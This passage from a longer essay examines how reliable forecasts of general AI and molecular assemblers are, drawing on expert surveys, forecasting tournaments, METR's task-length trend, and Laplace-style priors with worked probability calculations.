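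The poll suggests that the famous quotations exaggerate the field's optimism, but by 1972 its members had seen more than 15 years of slow progress and might have answered differently in 1960. Even in 1960, though, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider did not commit to a date. He mentioned an Air Force estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which would leave about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but he wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

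After about 1973, few experts discussed general AI as something to expect soon. Investors became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mainly about expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Expert systems later disappointed many of their buyers, but that is weak evidence about forecasts of general AI, because hardly anyone was making such forecasts.

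### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the median answer from a group of experts, and the stated year if the forecaster predicted AI somewhat below or above human level. This involved some guesswork, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline.

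About a third of the predictions (34 of the 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The other dates varied widely. Forecasters often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for after 2100. The 15 predictions that had failed by the time of the study tended to place AI about as many years ahead as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the old ones' mistakes. But a prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so a set of failed predictions will always underrepresent distant dates, however good the forecasters were.

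The collection also let them test the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law also implies that older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017) in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data.

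Muehlhauser offered another explanation for the cluster of forecasts at around 20 years. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter time seems unreasonable without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. He estimated that the median forecast had been moving about a year later with each year that passed, as it would if people kept choosing a similar number of years ahead instead of predicting a fixed date.

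The 95 predictions are also not all independent. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined in a related collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of the same circle read each other's arguments, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their dates separately.

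### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made practically the same predictions. Of the 62 predictions from "experts", 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the 33 from "non-experts". This suggested that knowing about AI didn't help anyone predict when it would arrive.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison rested on a mistake. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how the forecaster had reached the date, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", which apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date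 would therefore have counted as a non-expert.

Several people were in both groups, including Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good, because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what each forecaster did for a living:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
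|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. But the dataset includes only about 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is seven people, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts also found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates, with a median of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers.

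The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are accurate. AGI researchers may know something that other people don't, or people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it. We can't tell which from the dates alone until general AI arrives.

AI Impacts found that predictions in surveys were roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though about half of the surveys showed no real difference. Someone who expects AI in 2100 has less reason to announce it than someone who expects it soon, and journalists have less reason to report it.

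### Survey dates since 2016

Surveys with a defined sample avoid some of this bias. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

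| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. An unbiased forecaster should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions to earlier dates suggest that the original dates were too late. The revisions don't prove this, because the later surveys drew on researchers from six leading publication venues instead of two, and the whole field could have become too excited.

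The second column of dates is hard to reconcile with the first. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The dates ought to be close, but in the latest survey they are 56 years apart, and the change of wording moved the date more than eight years of AI progress did. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and questions probably contribute. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of judges, nurses and priests, while "task" makes them think of something they could give to a computer.

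The dates also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents are asked for the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, while others are asked for the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all its questions the same as in earlier rounds, which makes the trend across rounds more trustworthy than any single date.

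Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. To turn these answers into one curve, the analyst fits a distribution to each person's answers and then combines the distributions, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give a 90%, a 30% and a 15% chance of general AI by 2040. The average is 45% and the median is 30%, so the date with a 50% chance depends partly on which of these the analyst uses.

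The latest survey was also out of date when it appeared, because researchers answered it in December 2024, before anyone had used the models of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. It believes the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the academic venues where it found its respondents. If those researchers expect general AI sooner, as some interviews suggest, the median for the whole field would be earlier than 2042.

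### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Whether it outperformed the average pupil is debatable, but few teachers would have dated the essay milestone as late as 2026.

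Forecasting tournaments provide clearer tests, because participants give probabilities for results that organisers can look up. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions about subjects such as politics and economics. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it calculated how much probability each group had given to results at least as good as those AI systems had achieved:

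| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so their Brier penalty was about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The experts' penalty was only a little better, at about 0.84.

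All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so a person who misjudged that would probably have missed all of them. The superforecasters' general skill didn't prevent these errors, but knowledge of AI helped somewhat. In 2026 the institute again warned that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts that were too low for benchmark scores don't show that dates for general AI are too late by a similar amount. A benchmark is a fixed target with a published score, and companies work hard to raise scores that everyone can see. Someone could underestimate every score in the table and still be right that AI will take decades to do all the work of a good nurse or manager.

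### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. It counts AI as general only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most panellists do agree before 2100, the experts' median year for that agreement is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

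The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. If there is an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. The experts' even-odds date is therefore later than 2050. (This is approximate, because medians for two separate questions don't combine exactly.)

LEAP asks what panellists will agree on because somebody has to decide whether general AI has arrived, but this can be confusing. *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally presented answers about a "rapid" AI scenario as the probability that it would happen. After criticism, FRI changed the wording to explain that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario as the closest match in 2030. This differs from a 23% chance that the scenario happens, because somebody could be certain that 23% of panellists would choose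 it and equally certain that they would be wrong.

The experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

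Forecasts on Metaculus, a website open to anyone, are earlier. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question is harder partly because it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Its median was about 2031 in late 2024, so it moved later while AI was improving quickly. Forecasters may have decided that robots or the other requirements would take longer than they had thought.

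The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has also moved its dates both later and earlier. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves faster and faster. The group graded the scenario early in 2026 and found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three years. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the group, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

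Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI was already better than human researchers at month-long projects. One difficulty is that testing whether a new algorithm improves a model can take a long time, however quickly an AI system thinks of it.

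Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers could be better informed because they see unreleased models first, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain from it.

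The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines general AI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Once it arrives, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. A reader interested in employment could therefore use a date about ten years later.

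| Forecast | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 (from the title) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
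| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

The order of the table roughly follows how much each definition requires, so some of the 71-year spread comes from people forecasting different events. The rest is real disagreement. For example, Alexander and LEAP forecast fairly similar events, but their dates are more than a decade apart.

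Some of the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. AI Impacts asked survey respondents to suppose that science continues without major disruption. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to it, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. If companies or governments did slow development, the arrival of general AI after 2042 would not necessarily mean that the respondents had misjudged the technical difficulty.

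### METR's task-length trend

Alexander bases his dates partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

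The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Other groups' later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

This lets forecasters do what they could not when Armstrong and Sotala were writing, which is to calculate a date as they would for a computing trend, by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed.

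If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, it would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That would take about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and two years if each takes seven. A model would then complete month-long tasks half the time sometime between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

A working decade is about 120 times as long as a working month, but if the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, raising the target from a month to a decade delays the calculated date by only a little over two years. People who accept this trend and think it measures general ability therefore tend to give early dates, even if they disagree about how long a task general AI must be able to do.

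The current length is the weak point. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. By spring 2026 the best models were completing most of its longest tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% correction shifts a forecast date by only about five weeks. The difference between a true horizon of 16 hours and one of 60 shifts it by almost eight months, and not knowing the true horizon also makes it unclear whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

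Even with longer tasks, METR would still need ones it can score, with clear instructions and a definite result. Much of a month's work involves goals that change, other people's moods and mistakes that come to light a year later. Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. One of Alexander's own reasons for later dates is that AI may be unable to learn continuously on the job as people do, which a score on separate tasks might not reveal.

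### Disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of what it had seen.

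OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the era of general AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed Brockman's suggestion.

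Both scores are real measurements, and which one to use depends on the question. A company that uses Astra will also use whatever software makes it work best, so 99.9% could be a better guide to what customers can do with it. The lower score is a better measure of how well the model handles something new without help designed for it, which is closer to what most people mean by "general". A forecast that AI would reach human level on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would be right or wrong depending on the harness.

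Researchers disagreed widely in a poll soon afterwards. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October. The poll defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it was impossible.

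The poll is small, and researchers with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Still, everyone had the same definition and knew about the same products. If 23 of 103 specialists think general AI has arrived and most of the others don't, a forecaster's score depends on who judges it. Someone who gave general AI a 10% chance of existing by October 2026 takes a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the judge decides it hasn't arrived and 0.81 if the judge decides it has.

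A stricter definition can make a forecast easier to judge. In 2016, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not exist within ten years. He defined it as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations. By that definition he was right, because many of those occupations involve physical work that no AI system or robot can yet do. Under the Cybernews definition, most of the poll's respondents would have judged the same prediction right, and about a fifth would have judged it wrong.

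### Is general AI now a partly measured technology?

One reason to think forecasts of general AI may have become more reliable is that forecasters now get feedback. In 2012 general AI had no product and no series of measurements, and forecasters had no way to find out whether they were improving. Companies now sell systems that do some of the work expected of general AI, and organisations such as METR measure each new model within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute can tell its panellists within a year or two which of them underestimated progress on a benchmark. The AI Futures Project could calculate that measured progress was about a third slower than in its scenario and change its dates. Such feedback is one of the conditions under which experts tend to do well, and nobody forecasting molecular assemblers has it.

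The other answer is that people are measuring something related to general AI without knowing how closely related it is. When nearly every model does well on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, so no single measure tracks progress from the first systems to general AI. Nobody can say what score would count as general AI, as the reaction to Astra showed. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that general AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought current methods are enough. If the majority is right, general AI depends partly on a new insight, and the upward trend on software tasks can't show when somebody will have it.

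How much a forecaster should rely on the measurements depends on what they want to date. The measurements are useful for predicting a measured skill over the next year or two. Someone who extended METR's trend in 2025 would have done better than the superforecasters did by judgement in 2022, and could have said in advance what result would prove them wrong. If general AI is defined as something close to what the tests measure, such as AI that can complete month-long software projects, the trend is probably the best evidence available, and if it continues, the forecast date might be wrong by a year or two.

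If general AI must be able to do every occupation, most of the uncertainty about its date concerns work on which nobody is measuring AI's progress. Forecasters have good data on tasks that resemble programming and mathematics, but almost none on the work that may take longest to automate. There is no equivalent of METR's horizon for construction, hospital care or negotiation, and the survey dates for full automation are correspondingly vague.

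## How can a date be estimated when there is no trend to extend?

Forecasters can extend measured trends for some of the skills that general AI would need, but they have no such trend for molecular assemblers. They can still estimate a date from how long people have tried without success, how long similar technologies took, or the steps that remain.

### Counting the years without success

The simplest method uses only the length of the wait so far. It comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day until now. His answer assumes that the trials are independent and that, before the first trial, every possible chance of success is equally likely (Zabell, 1989). Under these assumptions, after $m$ trials with no success, the chance of success on the next one is $1/(m+2)$.

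For a technology, a trial can be a year of research. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year but nobody knows what it is. Before research starts, the forecaster treats the technology as if it had already had one success and $b$ failures, so the chance of success in the first year is $1/(1+b)$. Each real failure adds one to the count. (In mathematical terms, the forecaster's belief about the yearly chance is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and $b$, and each failure raises the second parameter by one.) After $T$ years without success, the chance that the next $n$ years all fail too is

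$$\frac{b+T}{b+T+1}\times\frac{b+T+1}{b+T+2}\times\cdots\times\frac{b+T+n-1}{b+T+n}=\frac{b+T}{b+T+n}$$

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of arrival within those $n$ years is therefore

$$P=\frac{n}{b+T+n}$$

When research begins, $T$ is zero and the chance reaches 50% at $n=b$. So $b$ is the number of years within which a forecaster at that point would give the technology a 50% chance of arriving. Laplace's original rule sets $b=1$.

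With $b=1$, the rule gives even odds that something absent for $T$ years will stay absent for at least another $T+1$ years, as *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains. This works badly for anything we already expect to take a long time. For example, it would give a building finished a month ago an even chance of coming down within about another month.

The length of a trial is also arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes in the past ten years. If a trial is a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, it gives 48%. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, which is the same as setting $b$ to zero, but warn that the limit gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect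 a long wait and the record is still short.

### Davidson's estimate for general AI

The most thorough application of this rule to AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written when he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that general AI hasn't arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

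After 64 years of failure, with 16 years left, Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of general AI by 2036. But it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Davidson thought this far too optimistic for an ambitious project. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, or $b=299$, which lowers the estimate for 2036 to 4%.

He then tried two other definitions of a trial. The first counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. This raised the estimate to 8%, because he put the growth of AI research at 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. The second counts each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system, and it gave an estimate of 15%. When he combined all three definitions and gave a 10% initial weight to general AI being impossible, he got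 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson gets around this by choosing the chance of success over a longer period, such as 20 years, and working backwards, so it hardly matters whether a trial is a month or a year. But someone still has to choose that chance, and the choice affects his result more than anything else. If a trial is a calendar year, a first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives a 12% chance of success by 2036, while 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

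Davidson's forecast runs for another ten years, but some of his assumptions are already out of date. His cautious scenario assumed the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and his central one assumed $1 billion. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious figure 13 years early. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having had "bad AI timelines", although he wasn't singling out Davidson's report. If general AI arrives by 2036, the Brier penalty for an 8% forecast will be about 0.85.

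The rule ignores progress in AI, as the calendar-year version also shows. With 70 years of failure and ten years left before the target date, it now gives $10/(299+70+10)$, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% when Davidson used it. AI improved enormously in between, but the rule counts each of those years as another failure. Davidson excluded AI's achievements deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence. He also wrote that the method isn't useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Forecasters now have some such measurements for general AI, so they should give his 8% much less weight than they might have in 2021.

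### Assemblers after 40 years

Molecular assemblers suit the method better, because there is so little other evidence. If we start counting in 1986, when *Engines of Creation* came out, there have been 40 years without success, and 24 remain until 2050. Laplace's $b=1$ gives

$$\frac{24}{1+40+24}=37\%$$

and Davidson's $b=299$ gives

$$\frac{24}{299+40+24}=6.6\%$$

Both figures assume that assemblers are possible. Suppose that in 1986 a forecaster gave this a 50% chance. If assemblers are impossible, 40 years without one were certain. If they are possible, the chance of 40 years without one was $b/(b+40)$, which is 2.4% for $b=1$ and 88% for $b=299$. Starting from even odds, the chance that assemblers are possible is now

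$$\frac{0.024}{0.024+1}\approx 2.4\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.88}{0.88+1}\approx 47\%$$

Multiplying by the earlier results gives the chance of an assembler by 2050:

$$0.024\times 0.37\approx 0.9\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.47\times 0.066\approx 3.1\%$$

The forecaster who started out more optimistic, with $b=1$, now gives the assembler a lower chance than the one with $b=299$. If an assembler is possible, $b=1$ implies a 98% chance that it would have arrived by now, so its absence is strong evidence that it is impossible. With $b=299$ that chance was only 12%, so its absence is weak evidence.

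More generally, with an initial 50% chance that assemblers are possible, the forecast for 2050 is

$$\frac{12\,b}{(b+20)(b+64)}$$

This probability is never more than about 7.7%, which it reaches when $b$ is about 36. If $b$ is smaller, the 40 years of failure are stronger evidence that assemblers are impossible, and if it is larger, assemblers would probably take longer to arrive. So if we accept the 50% and the rule, we can put an upper limit on the forecast without knowing how hard assemblers are to build. Replacing the 50% with 20% or 70%, the ends of Snodin's range for feasibility, would change the limit to 2.6% or 13%.

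The length of a trial also matters more when the technology might be impossible. If Laplace's rule counts months instead of years, its first figure is still about 37%, but the figure that allows for impossibility falls from 0.9% to 0.08%. Counting months assumes a 50% chance of success in the first month, which is even more extreme than assuming 50% in the first year, and 480 failed months are strong evidence against it.

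The years since 1986 may not count in full either. Davidson's 1 in 300 was for a serious scientific field making a sustained effort, and there has never been such an effort to build assemblers. If each year of work on assemblers has been worth a tenth of a year in such a field, and this continues, then $T$ is 4 and $n$ is 2.4. With $b=299$ and the same 50%, the chance by 2050 falls from 3.1% to 0.4%. A large new research programme would raise $n$, so the forecast depends on how much effort people make from now on.

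### Choosing similar technologies

One way to set the rule's $b$ is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. If half the technologies in the class arrived within 75 years of the first serious attempts, $b$ is about 75.

Davidson used four reference classes for general AI:

- **Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He considered this class the most relevant, but cut the chance of success well below what the list implied, partly because it contained no failures.
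- **Technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020.** If the method implies that several world-changing inventions will arrive every decade, the first-year chance must be too high.
- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** He assumed there had been two in history, which suggested a first-year chance below 1 in 130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones is settled each year. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant.

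The second class is also useful for checking forecasts for other technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested that Davidson's estimate should also apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If researchers started ten such projects, each with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the rule would give about 0.9 expected successes in the first decade, or about 0.3 if each chance were 1 in 300. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 a decade, which fits 1 in 300 better.

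Assemblers can be compared with powered flight and fusion power. The Wright brothers flew 12 years after Otto Lilienthal began his glider flights in 1891, but 104 years after George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. American fusion research began in 1951, so the wait for fusion power is already at least 75 years. The table uses these waits as $b$.

| Comparison | $b$ | Assembler by 2050, if possible | With an initial 50% chance that it is possible |
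|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, from Lilienthal | 12 | 32% | 5.9% |
| Fusion, if it arrived today | 75 | 17% | 6.8% |
| Flight, from Cayley | 104 | 14% | 6.0% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 169 | 10% | 4.6% |
| Davidson's central value | 299 | 6.6% | 3.1% |

Moving the start of flight from Lilienthal to Cayley changes the third column more than replacing flight with fusion does. Cayley's sketch seems closer to Drexler's 1986 book, since both described a machine long before anyone could build it. Lilienthal had a machine that flew, and nobody working on assemblers has an equivalent. This is a reason to prefer the 14%, or a lower figure based on fusion, which still hasn't arrived.

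Fusion is probably a better comparison than the Wrights' airplane in other ways. The Wrights could build a glider cheaply, test it the same day and change it. Assembler researchers, like fusion researchers, would need expensive equipment and would have to produce many intermediate results that nobody will buy. But fusion has had far more funding, so if assemblers need as much work and continue to get less money, they should take longer.

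In the last column, the estimates based on flight and fusion are nearly the same, at about 6–7%. A shorter expected wait makes arrival by 2050 more likely if assemblers are possible, but it also makes the past 40 years without one stronger evidence that they aren't. The 50% assumption therefore matters more than the choice between flight and fusion, and neither comparison helps us set it. People already knew that flight and fusion were possible, because birds fly and the sun runs on fusion. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things in water, but nothing in nature shows that a dry, general-purpose assembler can work.

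To estimate the chance that a technology is possible, forecasters have to use a reference class that includes some technologies that turned out to be impossible, such as turning lead into gold by chemistry. The class also has to include unfinished projects like fusion, along with how long each has taken so far. A list of famous inventions leaves out both, so it makes success look quicker and more certain than it is. Forecasters should choose the class and decide when each wait starts before they look at how long the waits were. Otherwise they can easily pick whichever comparison gives the date they already had in mind.

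### Dividing the work into milestones

A forecaster can also list the steps that have to happen first and estimate how long each will take. Muehlhauser described people who name abilities that AI still lacks, such as long-term memory and planning at several levels of detail, and conclude that general AI must be at least 20 years away. He hadn't seen anyone base such a minimum on much more than gut feeling, and he said the same of his own forecasts.

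Milestones are more useful if each has a probability and a sign that would show somebody had reached it. Here is an example for assemblers, with invented probabilities:

| Milestone | Sign that it has happened | Chance by 2050, given the milestones above |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable placement | Two laboratories bond a chosen molecule to a chosen site 99 times out of 100 | 60% |
| Solid object | A machine builds a three-dimensional structure from 1,000 placed molecules | 40% |
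| Working part | A structure made this way can itself position another molecule | 40% |
| Assembler | A programmable device builds two different objects of a million atoms each | 25% |

The chance of reaching all four by 2050 is

$$0.6\times0.4\times0.4\times0.25=2.4\%$$

The last column gives conditional probabilities, so the milestones don't have to be independent. A common mistake is to estimate each milestone's chance on its own and multiply the results. Here those chances are 60%, 24%, 9.6% and 2.4%. The last figure is already the answer, because nobody can reach the fourth milestone without the others. Multiplying all four gives 0.03%, which is about 70 times too low.

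Davidson's report shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. He supposed that general AI needed several separate achievements and applied Laplace's rule to each one, counting from 1956. With one achievement left, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 20%. With two left it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The 0.8% figure would be the same if researchers had needed 1,000 achievements and already finished 997. Assuming independence means ignoring those 997 successes, which a sensible forecaster would take as a sign that the last three might also be manageable.

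Leaving out a step causes the opposite error. If the table for assemblers is missing a step with a 50% chance of success, the true figure is 1.2%. As with the fusion plan, the forecaster can't tell from the list that something is missing, but can partly correct for this by adding a row for unforeseen problems, with a probability based on how often similar projects ran into them.

An estimate based on a list of steps can also be too low because the list describes only one route. The milestones in the table are for Drexler's dry machinery, and the soft path through proteins and DNA would need its own list. If the soft path had an independent 3% chance of producing an assembler by 2050, the chance of getting one by either route would be about 5.3%.

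No study in the record compares dates from milestone lists with dates from simpler methods, so the case for milestones is mainly that they let a forecaster revise the estimate before the final deadline. Suppose the forecaster gives reliable placement a 30% chance by 2035 and a 60% chance by 2050. If it hasn't happened by 2035, its chance of happening by 2050 drops to $0.3/0.7$, or 43%, and there is less time for the remaining steps. If it has happened, the chance of an assembler by 2050 rises from 2.4% to at least 4%.

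A milestone is useful only if it is on the way to the goal. Some early AI researchers wrongly believed that championship chess was a step toward general AI.

### How to state the estimate

A usable forecast starts with a criterion for arrival that an outsider could check. The last row of the milestone table could be that criterion for assemblers if it also required independent confirmation and set a limit on misplaced atoms.

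Next come probabilities for several dates, including a share for "never". With $b=299$, 40 years of failure and an initial 50% chance that assemblers are possible, the no-success rule gives:

| By the end of | Chance that an assembler has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% |
| 2050 | 3% |
| 2100 | 8% |
| 2200 | 16% |
| Never, because it is impossible | 53% |

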